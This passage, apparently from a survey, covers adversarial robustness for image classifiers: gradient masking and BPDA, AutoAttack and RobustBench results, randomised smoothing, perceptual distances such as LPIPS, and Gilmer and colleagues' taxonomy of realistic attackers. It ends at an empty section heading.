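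An exact rule has mattered in practice because many published defences did not work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They broke six completely, cutting accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and a seventh partly, cutting it to 55%. These figures are for each method alone, though some designers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The attacks stayed within the limits each paper had set, so their success contradicted its claims. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences they did not break, kept an accuracy of 47%.

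### Gradient masking

All seven of the broken defences relied on gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. PGD then fails, so the model looks robust to anyone who tests it only with PGD. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defence's design can cause this and found an attack for each.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. A defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. The output then moves in jumps, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the rounded image is close to the original, it is often enough to pretend that the rounding isn't there. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation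 (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or transform the image at random, so that one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** come from defences that process the image through a long loop of computation, in which the slopes grow out of control or shrink to nothing. The attacker writes the image as a function of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and searches over that variable without having to differentiate through the loop.

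Five results suggest that an attack has gone wrong, not that the model is robust, because each reverses an order that ought to hold: a one-step attack does better than an iterated one; a black-box attack does better than a white-box one; an attack with no limit on the change fails on some images; random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed; or a much larger budget brings no more success.

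Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate has levelled off. But they don't think any checklist is enough. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may defeat those attacks by accident. The decisive test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence in order to break it.

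### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their results depend on who designs them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, intended as a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

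1. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the ball and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
2. The second uses the same search with a loss based on the gaps between scores. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
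3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, makes up to 5,000 queries to the model, and keeps whatever helps.

The second attack is there because the size of a network's scores can mask its gradients. Suppose a network gives two labels scores of 2 and 1. The softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.73, and the cross-entropy has a useful slope. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of 1. A computer rounds that to 1, and the slope disappears. The loss that Croce and Hein propose, in its simplest form, is

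−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, the maximum is over the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. For one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.7%, as if the model were almost perfectly robust. The full set of four attacks cut it to 40.2%.

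Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding those that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts. Several defences reported to beat Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network proved much weaker than it. That network's robust accuracy fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

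No single attack would have been enough. The cross-entropy attack overstated one model's robustness by 89 points, FAB overstated robustness by as much as 59, and Square Attack by as much as 70. The second attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points from the best result, but Square Attack usually did better on MNIST.

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and restricted the models it accepts. It excludes models that generally have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. It also turned one of the warning signs into an automatic check, which flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks leave. A defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this rule. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack caused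 much of the drop. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

A fixed test can still mislead, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a component to a model already on the list. The components are MeanSparse, which simplifies the model's internal features after training, and a block that follows a differential equation.

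| Added component | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three seemed to improve on the base model under AutoAttack, but did worse than the base model under an attack suited to the component. For MeanSparse, this attack was PGD with the BPDA technique. For the differential-equation block, adding adversarial examples computed on the base model was enough. The exact rule worked as its defenders say it should, since others could check the claimed gains and show that they weren't real, but AutoAttack alone would not have revealed this.

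### What a ball makes provable

A network that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against another. A proof would rule this out, but it needs a precisely defined set of changes. The L-infinity ball suits proofs because it limits each input value to an interval. For example, if two pixel values lie between 0.47 and 0.53 and between 0.17 and 0.23, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must output something between 0.71 and 0.89. Carrying such intervals through every layer gives a range for each label's score. If the bottom of the correct label's range is above the top of every other label's range, no change in the ball can alter the answer. However, the intervals widen from layer to layer, and in a large network they usually become too wide to prove anything.

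Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works for networks of any size. It starts with an ordinary classifier and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the ordinary one gives most often across the noisy copies. If that label has probability p, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

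R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the input. A change δ moves the whole cloud, so some points may leave the region where the ordinary classifier gives the top label. The loss is greatest when that region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even then the label's probability is still at least

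Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst. A change of length 0.64 may lower it to 0.50, where another label could be equally probable.

A radius of 0.64 is larger than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it guarantees much less in L-infinity. The corners of an L-infinity ball are √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as its faces, so the largest such ball that fits inside the guarantee has a radius of about 3/255. More noise raises R for a given p, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers p. The radius is also limited because p has to be estimated. Even if the ordinary classifier gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

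A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so together they can determine it almost exactly. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy only to 32.64%. For the MNIST model that best resisted attack in their tests, Croce and Hein report a proved lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, however, such guarantees come with low accuracy on unaltered images, and the network with the 32.24% guarantee classifies only 44.73% of them correctly.

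Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs guarantee less than those in cryptography. A proof that no adversarial example exists near a given set of test images doesn't cover an image outside that set. Randomised smoothing can compute, for each new image, a radius within which the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. The software that produces proofs can also be faulty. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that a test suite called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

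### Progress and its price

Results from different years are comparable because the budget and the test have stayed the same. The table gives the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as of April 2026. Each model's accuracy is measured under the strongest known attack on it.

| Best entry up to | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
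|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | additional images |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | additional images |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | additional images |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

An ordinarily trained network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The gains since 2018 are large, and clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. They have come mostly from doing more of the same, as Croce and colleagues observed when they found that the best entries were still variants of PGD training with extra data and other refinements. More than half of the improvement came by 2019, and the list has no entry newer than 2024. The leading model still fails on 26% of test images, about 6% without any attack and another 20% under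 attack. (Its developers also compared its answers with people's, since some of those failures may not be real errors.)

Rando and colleagues accordingly call norm-bounded robustness largely unsolved after a decade of work, but they think it is still worth studying. Research on attacks, in their view, can aim either to secure real systems or to advance scientific understanding, and a small, well-defined problem is more productive for the second aim. They argue that if the field can't solve such a problem, it has little hope of solving problems that lack a clear definition, in which they include most attacks on language models.

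Robust models lose some accuracy on ordinary images, and the size of the loss depends on the comparison. The leader's clean accuracy is only about one point below that of RobustBench's ordinary network, but that network is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary model on record, which is 99.5% accurate. On average, the robust models fell short by 12.0 points, and the ten most robust by 5.9. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points, which is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training itself. That gap was smaller for L2-trained models (3.5 points) and larger on ImageNet (8.5) and on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes (17.5). Captions to two of the paper's charts put the ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 64%, but its tables contradict this and agree with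 the leaderboard.

A few percentage points of accuracy can matter a great deal in use. The leading robust model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on unaltered images may be too much. This weakens the case for deploying robust models more than the case for studying them.

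### Other norms and unforeseen changes

Defenders often hope that robustness inside the norm ball is more than a necessary condition, and that training for it will also help with changes outside the ball. Geometry guarantees very little of this, since the usual L-infinity and L2 balls each contain changes that the other excludes. Any wider robustness has to come from what the model has learned. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier tests, say that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness in other norms.

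The evidence is better for changes that weren't chosen to cause errors. Croce and colleagues tested the models in their collection on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and on new images from other sources. Models with higher robust accuracy generally did better on all of these. On the damaged images, robust models, especially L2-trained ones, significantly outperformed ordinary ones. This supports the stepping-stone claim, but the models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the benefit came from robustness.

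But L-infinity training also made models worse at recognising when an image belongs to none of their classes, and it left most of them too unsure of their answers. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 21 points on average, against 4 for an ordinary model, although a simple correction after training removed much of the difference.

Withstanding several kinds of deliberate attack at once is much harder, because the attacker can choose whichever kind works on each image. A model might withstand three kinds of attack on 70%, 60% and 50% of images, an average of 60%. If the failures fall mostly on different images, it could withstand all three on none. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their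 average had improved. This shows that a model with a good average can still fail completely in the worst case. It doesn't show that robust training is useless outside its own norm, because the worst-case result depends on how strong an attack the benchmark allows.

Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. That figure is weaker evidence because Talluri credits a gap of more than 23 points to Dai and colleagues elsewhere in the paper, so it may not be a separate measurement. Croce and colleagues suggested new leaderboards could cover robustness to several norms at once and to kinds of change not seen in training. The four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel analysed in July 2026 each still used a single L-infinity or L2 budget.

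## The case for a closer measure of visual similarity

Some critics of the norm ball keep the min-max problem and the aim of allowing only changes that people wouldn't notice, but they want a better measure of what people notice. They object that a norm applies the same rule to every pixel, whatever the picture shows there.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that noise is more visible on a flat area, such as a clear sky, than on a textured one, such as grass, and that the eye is more sensitive to changes in red and green than in blue. A uniform budget of 8/255 may therefore be too large for the sky and smaller than necessary for the grass. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial changes to hide visual information from vision-language models, got better-looking images with no fixed budget than with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and attributes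 this to the effect of texture on visibility.

The simplest remedy is to weight the pixels. The attack in *IAP* (2025) multiplies the change at each pixel by an estimate of how sensitive people are to changes there, and penalises the average. But this measure still compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, so it misjudges similarity when something in the picture moves.

In a 32 by 32 colour picture whose left half is black and right half is white, people would barely notice if the edge moved one pixel to the left. But this shift turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, so 96 of the 3,072 values change by 1.0, about 32 times the L-infinity budget of 8/255. The L2 norm of the change is √96, or 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget. Noise that changes every value by 8/255 has almost the same L1 norm (96.4 against 96) and stays within the L-infinity budget, though it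 may be easier to see on plain black and white.

### Rotations and warps

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the ball with a set of rotations and shifts. The attacker chooses only an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

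They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. An attacker has only three numbers to choose (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), and so can try every combination on a grid. Their grid had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack.

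| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| 200 gradient steps on the three numbers | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient steps did worse here than ten random guesses, though they work well inside a norm ball. The loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shifts vary, and the attack gets stuck on them. Robustness to pixel noise didn't carry over to these transformations. Under the grid attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks fell to 6.0% accuracy, and an MNIST network trained the same way fell to 1.2%, far below the ordinary MNIST network. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of each test image raised accuracy under the grid attack to 82% on CIFAR-10 and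 56% on ImageNet.

A 30° rotation is easy to see, so these results concern changes that preserve the label more than changes that are imperceptible. Shifts of at most three pixels, without any rotation, reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 66%.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Their attack, stAdv, gives each position in the new image a displacement and fills it with the value at the displaced position in the original. If that point falls between pixels, stAdv takes a weighted average of the four around it, so the image changes smoothly with the displacements and the attacker can compute a gradient. The attack then minimises

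L_adv + τ · L_flow.

L_adv falls as the model gets closer to predicting a chosen wrong label. L_flow sums the length of the difference in displacement between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Neighbours that move together add nothing to this sum, so the penalty discourages crumpling the picture but not sliding all of it sideways. With τ at 0.05, the attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against each of five ordinary networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, stAdv has no fixed budget, so it doesn't by itself define a robust accuracy that others could compare.

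### The cost of moving brightness

The Wasserstein distance does allow a budget. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image as a heap of brightness, rescaled to add up to one, and measure the least work needed to rearrange one image into another:

d(x, y) = min over Π of the sum of Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ.

Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit moved, which grows with distance. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its brightness in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its brightness in y. Moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel has a cost of 0.1. Making every pixel a little greyer can have a much higher cost, because brightness may have to move halfway across the picture.

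The attack is PGD with a different projection, which is hard to compute. For a 32 by 32 image, the transport plan Π has over a million entries, and the attacker has to solve for them after every step. Wong and colleagues add a term that favours spread-out plans, which turns the problem into a series of quick updates. They also allow brightness to move only to nearby pixels. The result always lies within the budget but may not be the nearest point that does.

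With a budget of 0.1, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training restored accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on clean images. A network with provable L-infinity robustness fell only from 66% to 61%, so in this case protection against pixel noise also helped against this attack. But *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed the exact distances and found that the approximate projection stopped well short of the budget, which made the attack much too weak. The 76% is therefore probably too high. The budget is also small. Shifting a white shape on a black background by one pixel moves all the brightness by one pixel, which gives a distance of 1.0, ten times the budget.

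### Asking people directly

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* uses human judgments of similarity instead of a formula. Its search method, CMA-ES, generates a small population of altered images, keeps the best few, and draws the next population from a distribution shifted toward them. This requires only a ranking, which a person can provide by picking the candidates that look closest to the original. The search uses only the model's labels, not its gradients. With populations of at most 20, participants reached a misclassified image after about ten questions, including on networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. But adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every image in every batch, and people can't answer questions at that rate. The ranking also doesn't establish whether the closest candidate is close enough to go unnoticed.

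### A distance learned from a network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) is an automatic substitute for human judgements of similarity. It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which collected a large set of these judgements and found that the internal activations of image networks matched them much better than earlier formulas did. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi based a threat model on LPIPS. They compute LPIPS as follows.

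1. Run both images through a trained network. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at each position.
2. Rescale every list to an L2 length of one, so that only the relative strengths of the activations count.
3. Divide the values in each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list, φ(x).

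The distance is then

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Two lists of length one that differ by an angle a are √(2 − 2 cos a) apart. In a network with five layers, turning every list by about 13° would therefore give a distance of 0.5. The original LPIPS also learns a weight for each activation from the human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights.

### Attacking within an LPIPS bound

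The allowed set is now every image with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. It has no simple shape, so both the step and the projection of PGD need replacing. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual PGD, approximates φ near the current image by a linear function. If J is the matrix of slopes of φ with respect to the pixel values, a small step δ changes φ by about Jδ. The attack looks for the step that raises the loss most while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ within a step size η, and that step points in the direction

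(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss. If φ simply returned the image, JᵀJ would drop out and this would be the ordinary L2 step. In general, the inverse steers the change toward directions that affect φ very little. Computing it exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates it with five rounds of a standard iterative method. If the image then lies outside the bound, the attack moves it back along the gradient of the distance, which usually takes two or three corrections.

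Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

L − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

so exceeding the bound costs something but staying inside it is free. It starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a run ends outside the bound, for up to five runs. If the last image is still outside, the attack projects it back.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA in the usual training loop. This version makes one run with a rising λ and skips the projection, so some training images fall slightly outside the bound. The network that computes LPIPS can be either a separate one, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or the one being trained, in which case the measure changes during training.

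### Results on attacks not seen in training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained networks against L-infinity and L2 attacks, stAdv, a recolouring attack and, on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), an attack on the JPEG encoding of the image. PAT used none of these attacks in training. The "all" column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly under every attack.

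| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | stAdv | Recolouring | All | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10: L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10: PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10: PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
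| ImageNet-100: L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100: L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100: PAT, own network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT resisted a far wider range of attacks than training on either norm ball. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this is because attacks that people notice about equally often have similar LPIPS distances but can differ enormously in L2 or L-infinity, so a norm ball that covered them all would be too large to train on. On CIFAR-10, they also trained a network on whichever of the four attacks was worst for each image. It classified 21.4% of images correctly under all four attacks, slightly less than PAT using its own network to measure distance, and took four times as long to train.

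PAT protects against a wider range of attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it was about 19 points worse against L-infinity attacks than training on those attacks. It also failed against LPIPS-bounded attacks, which it was designed to resist. LPA, the attack that searches the LPIPS ball most thoroughly, left only 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100. The scores for stAdv and recolouring are less certain than those in the first two attack columns, because AutoAttack covers only the norm attacks.

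### How researchers use these measures now

In several papers from 2026, the norm still limits the change to the image, and a learned measure only describes the result. Shirian and colleagues report LPIPS and DISTS, another learned distance, for their L1 attacks, and say that a lower score does not mean the change is invisible to people. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses such measures to check for hidden losses in visual similarity. Its attack keeps the average change fixed but concentrates more of it in the parts of the image that matter most to the model. When the share of the change in the most important tenth of the image rose from 11% to 28%, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 10.2% to 20.6%. The largest single change also grew, and the perceptual scores indicated some loss of visual similarity.

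*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares the LPIPS scores of an attack at 8/255 with those of everyday image edits. The attack averaged 0.067, while cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, and resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of cases, so the paper does not call it invisible. Visible changes at such a low average score are hard to reconcile with *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which describes changes as generally perceptible when LPIPS exceeds 0.5.

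LPIPS is also sensitive to movement, though less so than a norm. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) found that the LPIPS distance rises when an image is rotated by 30°, although the content is the same.

### Fooling the measure

LPIPS comes from a neural network, and small changes to an image can fool neural networks. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, chosen because every human judge had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They altered that version until the measure ranked it as farther from the reference than the other. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most about 4/255, and another attack changed a single pixel.

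PGD reversed 78% of the judgements that LPIPS had got right and 24% of those that L2 distance had got right. Changing one pixel reversed 82% for LPIPS and 43% for L2. LPIPS started with more correct judgements, so the table shows how many remained correct out of all 12,227.

| Measure | Before the attack | After PGD | After one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 20% | 17% |
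| DISTS | 91% | 72% | 31% |

LPIPS agreed with human judgments of similarity better than L2 did before it was attacked, but much worse than L2 did afterwards. DISTS agreed with them better than L2 both before and after a PGD attack, so learned measures are not all equally vulnerable. However, DISTS did worse than L2 when one pixel changed.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied the same idea to the bound itself. With changes of at most 0.05 per value, they raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. They consider such changes nearly imperceptible, though 0.05 is about three times the usual ImageNet limit. An LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 would therefore exclude some changes that people can hardly see, which is the fault LPIPS was meant to correct in the norm ball.

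Ghazanfari and colleagues then retrained the weights of LPIPS on adversarial examples to make a more robust version, R-LPIPS. When they used it to bound the two perceptual attacks at 0.5, the accuracy of the PAT networks on CIFAR-10 fell from between 2.1% and 26.6% under the original attacks to between 0% and 4.3%. This may exaggerate the weakness of PAT, because R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same small changes, so a radius of 0.5 may allow larger changes.

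Other attempts to make LPIPS-style measures robust have had mixed results. *E-LPIPS* (2019) averages LPIPS over randomly shifted, flipped, rescaled and recoloured copies, but spatial attacks that Ghildyal and Liu computed on ordinary LPIPS still reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds measures from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and reports the best robustness so far. R-LPIPS is itself trained with PGD within an L-infinity or L2 ball, so a measure meant to replace the norm ball may still need it to be reliable.

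### Why a perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* raises an objection that applies to any distance, learned or not. It defines a distance as aligned with the oracle label if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. It proves that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always gives the oracle label.

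Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could perfectly classify every image that has a label, using ten comparisons per image. They would take one example of each digit from 0 to 9 and give each new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 7, only the example 7 shares its label, so by the definition that example must be the nearest. The same argument works for the other digits.

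Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance. Let the distance between two images be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Every image is then closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who could build an aligned distance to train a robust classifier would therefore already have the classifier.

But defenders of learned measures don't need an aligned distance. A threat model needs only a region around each input in which the label stays the same, whereas alignment requires every photograph of a cat, in any pose or light, to be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. The lemma is also only about labels. The distance in the reverse proof is 0 between two cats that look nothing alike, so it would be useless for judging whether people would notice a change.

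The lemma means that any distance simple enough to write down will probably be wrong for some inputs. A small ball around such an input leaves out harmless changes, and a larger one includes changes that alter the label. A better measure can't remove this conflict, but its ball may include more harmless changes before it includes a harmful one. PAT's results suggest that LPIPS covers different kinds of harmless change better than a norm does, but the attacks on LPIPS show that it also misses some harmless changes that a norm ball would include. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that adversarial examples will persist until machine perception is much closer to human perception. If so, a distance computed from a network's activations will share some of the errors it is meant to help remove.

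## The case for starting from what attackers can do

Defenders who adopt a better measure of visual similarity still assume that an attacker has to stay close to some original input. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that most attackers don't have to. They define an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles another input. A defender should therefore start from a real system and ask who would attack it and what they could submit.

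### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they choose their own starting input and by what the finished input must still look like or do. Their five categories range from the least freedom for the attacker to the most.

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly, as long as the content survives. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.
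- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person. Suppose that face-recognition cameras look for a group of banned people, while guards who don't know their faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group can wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a particular payload. A spammer can build an image from scratch if people can still read the advertisement, and malware can take any form that still runs.
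- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera any object.

The boxing fans help the attacker, the guards oppose the attacker, and the thief has no audience. No one in these examples compares the input with an original. The guards never see the undisguised face, so it doesn't matter to them how much the disguise changes it.

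For the first category, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. They accept that subtlety often helps, because the attacker can deny the attack more easily or keep using it longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one, or start from a different input.

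### The rules that defence papers share

Many papers on defences did not say what the attacker could do, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred it from the experiments. They found nearly the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the model makes a mistake. These rules come closest to the category of indistinguishable change, for which Gilmer and colleagues had found no realistic case.

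The rules also usually require the defender to commit to one model and then face every possible attack on it, but the operator of a spam filter can retrain it when spammers change tactics. Gilmer and colleagues describe a filter that researchers designed to catch deliberately misspelled words, a common trick at the time. The filter had no worst-case guarantee, but it dealt with what spammers were doing.

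An attacker who receives random inputs can also succeed without changing them, by waiting for one that the model already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier. An attacker who submits unaltered CIFAR-10 images at random needs about 16 tries on average against the leading robust model, and about 200 against the best ordinary one.

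They also attacked the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed the background pixels without limit but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network misclassified every image. A cruder attack drew a line at a random angle across the picture and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Raising ε would not help, because a norm ball large enough to include such changes would also contain images of other digits.

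### The stop sign

Defence papers often motivate their work with an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could knock the sign over. This works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down. A classifier that resists faint noise but reads ordinary signs less accurately might not make the car safer.

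They make similar objections to two other proposed attacks. A driver could subtly alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. A spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at it would see the mismatch and reverse the payment. In both cases the attacker does better to fool both people and machines, but a norm-bounded change is designed not to fool people.

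*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* argues that nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale, so a defense can't rely on someone noticing a conspicuous change and reporting it. Automating the verification of millions of faces would have little point if a person had to check each one.

### What is known about real attackers

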